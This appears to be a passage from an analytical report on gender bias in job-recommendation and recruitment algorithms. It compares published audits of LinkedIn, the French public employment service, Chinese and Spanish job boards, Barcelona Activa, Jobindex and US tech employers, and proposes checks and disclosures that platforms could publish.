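John Jersin, a former vice president of product management at LinkedIn, described this problem at the company in MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021). LinkedIn's algorithms did not use members' names, ages, genders or races, but Jersin's team found that they still picked up patterns of behaviour that differed by gender. Men were more likely to apply for jobs that required more experience than they had, while women tended to apply only when they met the requirements. The algorithms could therefore recommend more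 senior jobs to men than to women "qualified at the same level", as Jersin put it.

This weakens one argument for using applications as the label. The engineers who built STAR prefer applications to clicks partly because people weigh their qualifications before applying. If women and men weigh the same qualifications differently, a model trained to predict applications will learn the difference.

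Leaving gender out of the inputs does little to prevent this, because behaviour and writing style can also reveal gender. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* discusses evidence that employers may still infer gender from résumés without names. A language model that reads whole profiles has access to similar clues.

To correct the bias, LinkedIn deployed a second algorithm in 2018 that adjusts the first one's output so that the users recommended for a job have a representative mix of genders. The article originally described the mix as "even", which was later corrected to "representative". If the adjustment affects only the lists that recruiters see, a woman's own jobs page could still contain fewer senior posts than a similar man's. The article describes no equivalent adjustment for that page and gives no figures for the bias before or after the change.

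### Recommendations compared with applications and hires

*Toward Job Recommendation for All* (Bied, Nathan and colleagues, 2023) reports some of the numbers missing from LinkedIn's account. It describes a recommender built for France's public employment service, then called Pôle emploi, using records of 1.2 million job seekers and 2.2 million adverts in one region. The system predicts which job a person will be hired for. Its main accuracy measure was recall, the share of hired people whose new job was among their top ten recommendations.

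The system's recall was 31% for women and 29% for men, a statistically significant difference, so a check only for worse accuracy among women would have found no problem. But the jobs it recommended to women paid about 0.7% less, were nearly 18 percentage points less likely to be full-time, and were over 40 points less likely to be in predominantly male sectors.

The researchers suggest that women's searches may be easier to predict because women give more weight to distance from home. If so, a constraint on which jobs women can take would also raise the system's measured accuracy for them.

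Some of these differences reflect what people asked for. To adjust for this, Bied and colleagues used each person's search criteria, which included occupation, experience, qualifications, location, and desired pay and hours. They trained one model to predict a feature of the recommended jobs, such as pay, from these criteria, and another to predict the person's gender. They then estimated how far the part of pay that the first model couldn't predict varied with the part of gender that the second couldn't predict. They repeated the analysis for the jobs people applied for and the jobs they got.

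| Women minus men | Recommended, unadjusted | Recommended, adjusted | Applied for, adjusted | Hired for, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −0.7% | −0.6% | −0.6% | −0.5% |
| Permanent contracts | −5.5 points | −3.3 points | −3.9 points | −3.1 points |
| Full-time jobs | −17.7 points | −6.6 points | −9.2 points | −10.1 points |
| Weekly hours | −2.5 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| Distance from home | −0.3 km | −0.2 km | −1.9 km | −2.6 km |

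The adjusted gaps in recommendations were mostly similar to or smaller than those in hires. The researchers conclude that the system does not make the labour market less fair to women. The results support this conclusion, but the standard is modest because a recommender can meet it by reproducing every existing gap.

Women took jobs 2.6 km closer to home than comparable men did, but the jobs the system recommended to them were only slightly closer, and that difference was not statistically significant. If women choose nearby jobs because they prefer to work close to home, the system may be missing that preference, even though its recall is higher for women.

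The adjusted results also leave out about a third of job seekers. The method needs women and men with similar search criteria, so the researchers dropped everyone whose probability of being a woman, estimated from those criteria, was below 5% or above 95%. Many of the people dropped were probably looking for work in fields dominated by one gender, where steering between occupations would matter most.

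### Accuracy and occupational segregation

Matching people to jobs by skills instead of job titles might help them move out of occupations dominated by one gender. Adhikari, Vethman and colleagues (2023), in *Gender mobility in the labor market with skills-based matching models*, tested whether such models would suggest a wider range of occupations. They had no real matching data, so they simulated it from O*NET, an American database of the skills each occupation requires. They counted two random sets of five skills as a good match if both came from the same occupation, and as a bad match otherwise.

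They built nine models by combining three ways of turning text into numbers with three ways of measuring similarity. Besides AUC, they calculated a "gender segregation risk" for each model:

1. Take an occupation and find the ten others that the model rates as most similar.
2. Average the share of women in those ten.
3. Repeat for every occupation, and calculate the correlation between each occupation's share of women and the average for its ten matches.

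A correlation of 0 would mean that the gender mix of a person's current occupation does not help predict the gender mix of the suggested occupations. Each cell in the table gives the AUC first and the segregation risk second.

| Text representation | Similarity learned from data | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (word counts) | 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.94 / 0.72 | 0.88 / 0.59 |
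| word2vec (word meanings) | 0.91 / 0.68 | 0.82 / 0.57 | 0.83 / 0.60 |
| Sentence-BERT (words in context) | 0.91 / 0.69 | 0.94 / 0.70 | 0.90 / 0.67 |

The more accurate models generally had a higher segregation risk, with a correlation of about 0.85. This is partly because the test defines a good match as two sets of skills from the same occupation, so models score higher when they keep people close to what they already do. But two of the models have the same AUC, 0.90, and segregation risks of 0.60 and 0.67, so a platform choosing between them could lower the risk without losing accuracy.

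Another weakness of the risk measure is that a correlation ignores the size of a change. Suppose a model suggests occupations that are 40%, 50% and 60% female to people whose current occupations are 10%, 50% and 90% female, respectively. The correlation is 1, the worst possible score, even though following the suggestions would make the workforce much less segregated. Reporting the average change in the share of women alongside the correlation would fix this.

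### Senior job adverts in Criteo's data

Job adverts can also steer groups towards different jobs. *Fair Job* (Vladimirova, Diemert and Pavone, 2024) describes data released by the advertising company Criteo on 1.07 million job adverts that it showed to web users over five months. The data marks each job as senior or not based on words in its title. Criteo did not know users' genders, so it used a proxy based on whether they mostly looked at products for women or for men.

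The first two rows of the table come from the company's records of whom it selected for the job campaign. The others follow from the counts in the released data.

| | Women, by proxy | Men, by proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the general advertising audience | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| Share of users selected for the job campaign | 39.2% | 60.7% |
| Senior jobs as a share of adverts shown | 64.3% | 68.8% |
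| Click rate on senior jobs | 0.76% | 0.72% |
| Click rate on other jobs | 0.67% | 0.55% |

The largest gap arose before the company chose which job to display. Men were about 1.8 times as likely as women to enter the job campaign. An AUC calculated from the adverts that users saw would not reflect this gap.

Within the campaign, women saw slightly fewer senior jobs than men, but they clicked on those they saw at least as often, so they don't seem to have been less interested. However, men's click rate was 32% higher for senior jobs than for other jobs, while women's was 15% higher. A model that maximised clicks would therefore gain more by showing senior jobs to men, even though both groups preferred them.

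Vladimirova and colleagues also trained a model to predict clicks, with and without the gender proxy as an input. The average predicted click probability for senior jobs differed between women and men by 0.0032 with the proxy and 0.0028 without it. Removing the proxy narrowed the gap only slightly, which fits Jersin's account of LinkedIn.

These figures are only suggestive. Criteo sampled the data unevenly to protect business secrets, and the researchers warn against treating summary statistics as facts about the real campaign. Nobody can check how well the proxy matches users' actual genders, and the comparison of click models comes from a single run.

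### Matched profiles on job boards

Outsiders can test for steering by creating pairs of fictitious job seekers who differ only in gender. Zhang and Kuhn did this on China's four largest job boards in 2020 and 2021. They created 2,240 profiles looking for 35 types of job on each board, in four cities. Paired profiles had the same education, experience, current job and desired job, but different genders and names.

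The researchers logged in to both profiles in each pair at the same time and recorded the recommendations before either profile had any activity. They then logged in again every two weeks and, on three of those visits, used each profile to apply for the top ten jobs on its list. In total, the profiles received 177,320 recommendations.

Women and men saw mostly the same jobs, with 87.6% of the adverts appearing on both lists. Among the rest, the men's jobs paid 1.54% more and asked for about two months' more experience. Averaged over all recommendations, the pay gap was 0.2%. The wording differed more, with women's adverts more often asking for patience, carefulness or good looks, and men's more often mentioning leadership and working under pressure. In a 2024 version of the paper, Zhang and Kuhn reported that adverts shown only to women had 0.58 standard deviations more stereotypically female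 content than those shown only to men.

The gaps were present at the first login, so they must have come from the stated gender or the name. All four boards require users to state their gender, and Zhang and Kuhn note that China permits recommenders to use it. The gap in stereotypically female content grew after the profiles began applying, which suggests that the boards were learning from the applications. But the profiles applied for whatever the boards recommended, so real women who ignored stereotypical jobs might have seen the gap shrink.

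An earlier audit of automated job alerts on InfoJobs, a large Spanish job board, found no significant gender differences in the occupational level, pay or share of permanent contracts of the jobs offered. A user had reported on social media that changing her stated gender to male brought better-paid offers, and national newspapers covered the story. In *Examining potential gender bias in automated-job alerts in the Spanish market*, Martínez, Vinas and Matute (2021) registered eight matched profiles, four of each gender, in health and engineering. These received 3,438 offers over four weeks in 2019.

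This is weak evidence that InfoJobs treated women and men alike. Only 542 of the health offers stated a salary. If half went to each gender, a pay gap in health would have been statistically significant only if it reached about 6%, thirty times the overall gap on the Chinese boards. The profiles also contained little beyond a sector, a city, an age and a work history, so InfoJobs had few details from which to infer anything about the person when it sent alerts.

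Matched profiles work well for testing whether a platform uses stated gender, because nothing else differs within a pair. For the same reason, they can't detect the problem Jersin described. If a fictitious woman behaves exactly like a fictitious man, the model has no female pattern of behaviour to learn from, so LinkedIn's algorithms could have passed such a test while recommending less senior jobs to real women. The Chinese audit also provides little evidence about steering between occupations, since both profiles in a pair asked for the same occupation.

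### Clicks, applications, replies and hires

The choice of label also affects who sees which jobs. In this invented example, a platform shows each of four jobs to 1,000 similar members.

| | Clicks | Applications | Recruiter replies | Hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous technology company | 200 | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| Mid-sized firm with flexible hours | 120 | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Local accountancy practice | 80 | 40 | 16 | 3 |
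| Temporary staffing agency | 60 | 20 | 12 | 6 |

A different job ranks first under each label. A model could predict any of these outcomes perfectly, and its AUC still would not show whether that outcome was the right one to predict.

Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, list the labels that various recommenders use. A LinkedIn system from 2022 predicted applications and saved jobs, and Indeed's predicted clicks and applications. Several public employment services have tried systems based on hires. The researchers then derive what a recommender should rank by if its aim is to benefit job seekers:

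value of showing a job = P(apply) × P(hired if she applies) × average gain if hired

The gain is how much better the job is for her than continuing to search, averaged over the cases in which she would apply. A model of pApply estimates only the first factor. Under the researchers' assumptions about how tastes vary, the gain rises with the probability of applying, and the value is proportional to:

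P(hired if she applies) × −ln(1 − P(apply))

Suppose a woman has a 10% chance of applying for job A and a 2% chance of getting it if she does. For job B, the chances are 6% and 10%. Ranking by pApply puts A first. The formula gives 0.0021 for A and 0.0062 for B, so showing her B is worth about three times as much.

Job seekers' preferences and their hiring prospects differ a great deal. One ranking ordered jobs by job seekers' stated criteria, and another by predicted hires. The top job in the hiring ranking was on average 2,027th in the preference ranking, and the top job in the preference ranking was on average 4,403rd in the hiring ranking.

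Two field experiments with the French employment service tested several rankings. The service emailed job seekers a link to ten recommended jobs. The first experiment, in March 2022, had 18,947 participants. A mixture of the two rankings got higher ratings and more clicks than either one alone. Its click rate was about 4.8%, compared with 4.2% for the preference ranking.

The second experiment, in June 2023, had 30,973 participants and added two systems. One predicted applications, as pApply does, and the other combined information on preferences and applications to predict hires. Both had roughly twice the application rate of the preference ranking. Hires were too rare to compare reliably, so Bied and colleagues used their formula to estimate each list's value from the responses. The combined system came closest to the best possible ranking, with the application-based system not far behind.

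That result supports premise 3 because it suggests that predicting applications can approximate helping job seekers reasonably well. The support is limited because the estimate relies on the researchers' own model of job search, and they warn that the approximation could be much worse where recommendations influence applications more strongly. They also leave fairness to future work, and a label that works well on average could still work badly for one cohort.

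Switching to hires could even make steering worse. Suppose women and men each have a 5% chance of applying for a senior post and for an ordinary one. Employers hire 10% of the men who apply for the senior post but only 4% of equally qualified women, and 6% of applicants from both groups for the ordinary post. A pApply model would rank the two jobs equally for everyone, but the researchers' formula would put the senior post first for men and the ordinary post first for women. This may spare individual women some wasted applications, but fewer women would apply for senior posts, and the recommendations would reproduce the employers' prejudice.

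### Checks that detect steering

A platform can look for steering by comparing the jobs it recommends to similar members. It pairs each woman with a man who has the same qualifications, compares the average pay and seniority of their first ten recommendations, and resamples the pairs to calculate a margin of error. Deciding which members count as similar is the hard part, as these invented results show.

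| Women and men matched on | Pay gap in recommended jobs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% |
| Qualifications, experience and region | 6% |
| The same, plus current pay | 3% |
| The same, plus desired pay and hours | 1% |

Someone who believes that women's stated wishes are free choices would use the last row. But a woman may ask for less because she has always earned less, in which case matching on desired pay hides part of the steering. The French study adjusted for desired pay, so its 0.6% gap is closer to the last row than to the second. A platform should publish several rows and explain its choice. Every row also relies on the assumption that members with the same recorded traits are equally qualified. That is doubtful when profiles are thin or when men list skills they have barely learned, as Jersin said they often do.

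Fewer than a third of the InfoJobs health offers stated a salary, so a platform may have to estimate pay from the job title and employer. If employers that leave out salaries tend to pay more, measuring the pay gap from stated salaries alone could understate it.

To compare occupations, a platform can use the dissimilarity index, a standard measure of segregation:

*D* = ½ × sum over occupations of |share of women's recommendations − share of men's recommendations|

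If women's recommendations are 60% administrators, 30% analysts and 10% managers, and men's are 30%, 40% and 30%, then *D* is ½ × (30 + 10 + 20), or 30%, so 30% of women's recommendations would have to change occupation to match men's. If the index for members' current jobs is 40%, following the recommendations would probably reduce segregation. The index depends on how jobs are categorised. A category such as "accountant" can hide a gap between junior and senior posts, and chance differences raise the index when categories are very narrow and there are few members.

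Changing a real member's recorded gender, as the FairAware tool does with invented candidates, is an easy internal version of the matched-profile test. Like that test, it misses gender differences that reach the model through past behaviour, because that behaviour stays the same. Comparing recommendations with past applications or hires, as the French researchers did, shows whether the model widens existing gaps, but treats those gaps as an acceptable baseline.

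None of these checks shows whether women avoid senior posts by choice, but an experiment could help answer this. The platform would show a random sample of members several extra senior posts that they are qualified for among their first ten jobs. If the women then apply as often as similar men do, their earlier lists were probably limiting their applications. If they don't, the platform could tell a random half of the women that they meet the employer's requirements. A rise in applications among that half would suggest that low expectations were part of the reason they applied less often.

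The French experiments did something similar by showing some participants star ratings for how well a job fitted their preferences and how likely they were to be hired. Bied and colleagues pooled participants with and without ratings in their main analysis, so it does not show whether the ratings affected women and men differently. Even a well-designed experiment of this kind would measure only the short-term response. A woman who has seen few senior posts for ten years may need more than a month of different recommendations before she starts applying for them.

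## What audits of whole recruitment systems find

A woman who sees a good job and applies for it still has to get past the employer's screening software, a recruiter and a hiring manager. A ranking model's AUC measures only one step in recruitment, and small disadvantages at several steps can compound. If retrieval, ranking, the recruiter and the employer each select women at 90% of the rate for men, every step passes the four-fifths rule, but a woman's chance of getting through all four is 0.9⁴, or 66%, of a man's. Gaps can also cancel out, as when a recruiter seeks out women whom the search engine ranked too low.

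In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI in recruitment, Zhao and Wei (2026) argue that evidence about one part of a system supports claims only about that part. A good score on pairs of people and jobs does not show that the system found every suitable person or that employers made better hires.

Four recent studies cover more of the recruitment process. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) audited LinkedIn's search engine for recruiters from the outside. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) followed job seekers through Barcelona's public employment agency. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared recruiters with an algorithm at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) used hiring records from eight American technology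 companies.

| Study | Access | Cohorts | Main measure | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzad and colleagues | A paid recruiter account | Gender, race | Share of top results against share of all results | Too few women in the first 25 results |
| Galdón-Clavell | The agency's records, but not the search platform's ranking method | Gender, age, education, origin | Selection rates at each stage | Near parity overall, with large gaps in some sectors and pay bands |
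| Kaya and Bogers | The portal's internal logs | Gender | Women's contact rate divided by men's | 0.70 for the algorithm, 0.81 for recruiters, 0.85 for both together |
| Parasurama and Ipeirotis | Employers' application records | Gender | AUC, and women's share at each stage | Similar AUCs, but a balanced shortlist did not lead to balanced finalists |

All four studies examine people as candidates, and none covers a page of recommended jobs, so they can't confirm or refute LinkedIn's check of pApply. They are still relevant because STAR also feeds a product that ranks members for recruiters, and people who apply through the jobs page soon become candidates too.

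### An outside audit of LinkedIn Talent Search

In LinkedIn Talent Search, a recruiter enters job titles, skills and places and gets a ranked list of members. Behzad and colleagues audited it without LinkedIn's permission. They wrote a program to enter searches and copy the results from Recruiter Lite, a version that costs $170 a month. Their Recruiter Lite account showed at most 1,000 people per search and hid the details of anyone more than three connections away from the account's owner.

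Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers collected about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches. Forty searches used plain job titles, such as paralegal, in the New York area. The other 38 were detailed searches that a language model wrote from job adverts to imitate real vacancies. The researchers narrowed each one until they could copy the entire list of candidates and calculate the share of women.

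The researchers guessed gender from first names, mostly using American birth records, and left 2.3% of people unlabelled. When two of them labelled 5,700 profiles by hand from names and photographs, their labels matched the automatic ones 95% of the time. Software that guesses race from names matched the human labels only 65.5% of the time, so the researchers reduced its four categories to two, non-Hispanic White and everyone else, which raised agreement to 72%.

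LinkedIn reported in 2019 that it reordered these search results by gender. If women made up 40% of the people a search retrieved, they should also make up about 40% of the first 25 results, the first 50, and so on. LinkedIn measured departures from this with a figure called skew:

skew = ln(group's share of the first *k* results / group's share of all results)

A skew of zero means a group has exactly its proportional share. MinSkew is the skew of whichever gender is worse off. According to LinkedIn, reordering raised the average MinSkew over the first 100 results from −0.259 to −0.011, which means the worse-off gender went from 77% of its proportional share to 99%.

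Behzad and colleagues found an average of −0.213 over the first 100 results (81%) and −0.360 over the first 25 (70%). Both are significantly worse than −0.011, and women were usually the underrepresented gender.

MinSkew overstates the problem because it always measures whichever gender happens to have too few places. In a large pool that is 40% women, a random order would give an average MinSkew of about −0.19 over the first 25 results. The audit is good evidence that the account did not receive the proportional lists LinkedIn described in 2019, but chance could explain perhaps half of the shortfall at the top.

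In the searches based on vacancies, women's share of the first 25 results was 4.6 percentage points below their share of the whole list. When the researchers shuffled the candidates from all their searches, the shortfall was still 2.7 points, apparently because hidden profiles took up places without counting for either gender. The 1.9-point difference between the two shortfalls is about half a person in every 25. That is small for one search, but LinkedIn says more than 5.7 million people recruit with the product.

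The researchers also repeated searches over five days to see how long people kept their places in the results. In the job-title searches, 81% of the women in the first 25 results had dropped out four days later, compared with 73% of the men. Across both kinds of search, after adjusting for the number of days between searches, women's dropout rate was 7 percentage points higher than men's in the first 25 results and 4 points higher in the first 50. The researchers found no clear difference further down.

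A recruiter who returns to a search on Friday is therefore less likely to find a woman she noticed on Monday. This may not harm women overall, because if their share of the list stays the same, faster turnover puts more of them near the top, each for a shorter time. The audit also doesn't separate people who found a job from people the algorithm moved down.

The results for race were inconsistent. In the searches with the fewest hidden profiles, some lists favoured White candidates and others did not. The labels are too unreliable to support many conclusions about race, and Behzad and colleagues left these results out of the shorter version they published at the AAAI conference in 2026.

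The researchers conclude that LinkedIn probably still adjusts the results by gender, because the gap shrinks further down the list. This is weak evidence, since any list, even one in random order, comes to resemble the whole pool as it gets longer. LinkedIn's stated standard has also changed, so Talent Search could fail the 2019 standard and still meet the 2023 one. The 2023 framework uses predictive parity as the standard for recruiter search, which outsiders can't test because they can't see the scores or the outcomes.

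### A public employment agency in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's development agency, runs a service that matches job seekers to vacancies. When an employer sends in a vacancy, an analyst turns it into keywords and filters, then uses them to search TalentClue, a commercial platform. The analyst reviews the resulting profiles and sends the employer a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one person with one vacancy.

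Overall, women were hired at about the same rate as men. They made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. These shares give an impact ratio of 0.93, above the four-fifths (0.8) threshold.

Women's share of candidates changed significantly between matching and shortlisting in five of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the people matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, a drop of 12.4 percentage points. If those shares cover only women and men, a matched woman was less than half as likely as a matched man to be shortlisted. Women's share also fell by 6.8 points in industry and metallurgy, 4.4 in energy and 2.9 in logistics and trading. It rose by 4.9 points in healthcare.

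Shortlisting rates also varied with pay and hours:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Pay of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Pay above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The vacancies matched to women also paid less, with an average minimum salary of €16,492 against €17,639 for men. The gap appeared within 15 of the 20 sectors, so it did not arise only because women and men work in different fields. This gap would count as steering if the women and men had similar qualifications, but the records do not include qualifications, skills or experience.

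For the same reason, Galdón-Clavell can't say how much the platform, the analysts or the candidates' own backgrounds contributed to these gaps. TalentClue lets analysts filter people by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The vendor did not reveal its ranking method, even to the agency. About 24% of the records don't include gender. The overall parity is also uncertain, because the agency doesn't systematically collect employers' decisions, so its record of who got hired is probably incomplete.

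The records contain nobody aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The service may have failed to reach older people, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. Either way, comparing accuracy across cohorts would not reveal their absence, because AUC cannot be calculated for a cohort with no members.

The audit also shows that results can go out of date quickly. The gender gap in shortlisting narrowed from about 6.5 points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates for everyone roughly halved over the same years, which on its own would have cut the gap to a little over 3 points. The agency has no record of a deliberate change that would explain the rest of the narrowing. A platform that checks a model only before release, as LinkedIn reported doing with STAR, could miss a shift of this size in either direction.

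### Recruiters and an algorithm at Jobindex

Recruiters at Jobindex search more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, an algorithm has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or ignore. Kaya and Bogers had access to the company's logs because Kaya works there. They analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months, using members' stated gender or, if none was given, a guess from their first name.

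The audit's measure is the share of women with a CV online whom recruiters contacted, divided by the same share for men. For the algorithm alone, the ratio is calculated as if Jobindex had automatically contacted the algorithm's top picks.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations | 0.854 |
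| — candidates taken from the recommended list | 0.791 |
| — candidates found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Testing the algorithm alone would have made Jobindex's process look worse for women than it was. Late in the process, recruiters corrected part of the imbalance, even though Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender from them. Among recruiters who skipped the recommendations, the ratio rose from 0.687 for the people they saw in search results to 0.813 for the people they contacted.

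Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the algorithm together produce the fairest lists, but the evidence is weak because recruiters chose when to use the recommendations. The algorithm produced a list for every vacancy, which allows a rough check. Its top picks had a ratio of 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters looked at them, which implies about 0.68 for the rest. The algorithm's lists therefore differed by about 0.03 between the two groups before recruiters acted on them, which could explain most of the combined method's 0.04 advantage.

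The ratios also compare contacted people with everyone in the database, qualified or not. If Jobindex had many vacancies for electricians and few for secretaries, a low ratio might only reflect that mix. But women were under-represented in about 85% of the 87 job categories even when the researchers compared people within each category, so the mix of vacancies can't fully explain the low ratios. Choosing more women did not seem to make the lists less useful, because candidates gave very slightly more positive replies for vacancies with higher ratios, though Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired.

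### Similar AUCs at eight technology companies

Parasurama and Ipeirotis come closest to testing what similar AUCs imply for later stages. Their data recorded which of about 799,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs passed each stage, but not their scores. They therefore trained two models on résumés and job descriptions, one to predict who would pass the initial screening (AUC 0.83) and one to predict whom hiring managers would pass at the first interview (AUC 0.68). Neither model's performance differed significantly between women and men.

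The researchers then simulated a common diversity policy, in which the screening stage must shortlist equal numbers of women and men. They applied it to jobs with fewer female than male applicants.

| | Applicants | Shortlist | Finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share, all such jobs | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Women's share, engineering and technical jobs | 23% | 50% | 36% |

The policy raised women's share of the finalists only about half as much as it raised their share of the shortlist. The simulation assumes that managers judge women and men alike, so manager bias does not explain the smaller gain. Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply for a shortlist of 20. The policy takes the top 10 men (the best 14%) and the top 10 women (the best 33%), so the shortlisted women have lower screening scores on average. If managers look for the same things as the screening model, they will reject more of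 the women.

How much the policy increases the number of women finalists depends on how closely the two sets of judgements agree. Half the finalists would be women if the judgements were unrelated, and the policy would have no effect if they were identical. The average correlation in the data was 0.43, and it was higher in finance and engineering than in human resources or legal work.

In further simulations, Parasurama and Ipeirotis required the screening model to have equal error rates for women and men. This hardly changed who got hired, because the error rates were already similar. The most effective policy was to balance the shortlist with women and men whom the manager would rate about equally. The researchers conclude that when hiring has several stages, the screening model should be equally accurate for women and men and should also agree with managers equally often about each. The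 model did agree equally often on average, but the gap between women and men varied widely from job to job.

These models imitate human decisions, and no employer in the study used them to select anyone, so the shortlists are simulated. The study is still a reason to read the Barcelona results with care, because women's share can fall between two stages either through prejudice at the second stage or because the earlier stage selected women at a higher rate.

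### What insiders and outsiders can measure

To calculate a cohort's AUC, an auditor needs the model's scores and each member's responses to the jobs they were shown. Only the platform has both. Its staff can also use members' stated gender, examine the jobs left out at the retrieval stage, and run live experiments. Behzad and colleagues wanted to create fictitious candidates for controlled tests, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks hindered them.

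Insiders also lack some information, and what they lack depends on which organisation they work for. Jobindex has no data on hires, and Barcelona Activa can't inspect how TalentClue works. Parasurama and Ipeirotis could follow applicants through interviews, which job platforms normally can't observe, because their data came from software that employers use to manage applications. Official labour statistics were needed to reveal the missing older workers in Barcelona. Outsiders can also run the same test on competing platforms, as Zhang and Kuhn did in China.

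Outside auditors are also more independent. A company that checks its own model chooses the cohorts, the baseline and whether to publish. Insiders can still report unflattering results, as Kaya and Bogers did when they found that the algorithm at their own company, Jobindex, under-represented women. But nobody outside Jobindex can rerun their analysis. Zhao and Wei treat company publications as evidence of how a product works, not as independent proof that it works well. They add that audits by regulators can expose real failures but may leave out the provider's name and the details of the model.

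The Barcelona audit combined some strengths of both, because an outside auditor worked with the agency's own records. Its main gaps came from the vendor, which had not agreed to take part. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies require access to documentation, evaluation results and operating data before they buy such a system.

### What a company would have to publish

For outsiders to judge a cohort AUC check like the one on STAR, the company would have to publish:

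- **The model:** which model produced the scores, when the engineers tested it, and whether members see jobs in the order of those scores.
- **The examples:** what counts as a positive and a negative, the dates covered, and what happens to applications made on employers' own sites.
- **The AUC:** whether it is pooled or averaged over members, with what weights, and what share of each cohort it leaves out.
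- **The cohorts:** the seniority bands and regions, the definition of urgency and the date on which it applied, the source of the gender data, and the share of members with no label.
- **The results:** every cohort's AUC, with a confidence interval and the numbers of members, applications and skips.
- **The rule:** the baseline, the tolerance, the date on which the engineers chose them, and every cohort they tested, including any that failed.

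This would fit on two or three pages. Readers could then check the reasoning but would still have to trust the numbers. To verify the numbers, an independent auditor would need to recalculate them from a file with one row for each job displayed. Each row needs only a code for the member, her cohort, the score and whether she applied, so the file can omit names, job titles and employers. The auditor could test whether the file is genuine by comparing volunteers' rows with what appeared on their screens.

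Privacy is a serious objection to publishing AUCs for small cohorts. If a region has only one senior woman who is urgently looking for work, her cohort's AUC describes her alone. Someone could also compare two editions of a report and work out what changed when one person joined a cohort. The company could set a minimum cohort size and add a little random noise to each figure. An AUC based on 16 applications is too imprecise to be worth publishing anyway, and noise of 0.001 would make little difference for a cohort with 10,000 applications, where the margin of error is already about ±0.005.

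The company may also not want its engineers to handle gender or race data. LinkedIn's encrypted system already offers a way to avoid this when measuring per-member AUC, because it averages one value per member. A pooled AUC would need a different calculation.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection to publishing AUCs. LinkedIn has already published STAR's overall AUC, and competitors would learn little more from separate AUCs for women and men. Application counts by region are more sensitive, but LinkedIn could give the auditor exact counts and publish only ranges. Behzad and colleagues ask LinkedIn for other kinds of access that would not expose its models, such as test accounts that real recruiters never see.

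The hardest objection to answer is legal risk. A company that publishes a gap could face a lawsuit or bad press even if case mix fully explains the gap, while a competitor that never looked for gaps would not. Publishing the adjusted gap beside the raw one would help, but a company acting alone would still be at a disadvantage. A rule covering every large platform would spread the risk if it were enforced. Galdón-Clavell cites research by Wright and colleagues (2024) on New York's audit law, which found that only 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit. Of the posted audits, 96% reported impact ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results did not post them.
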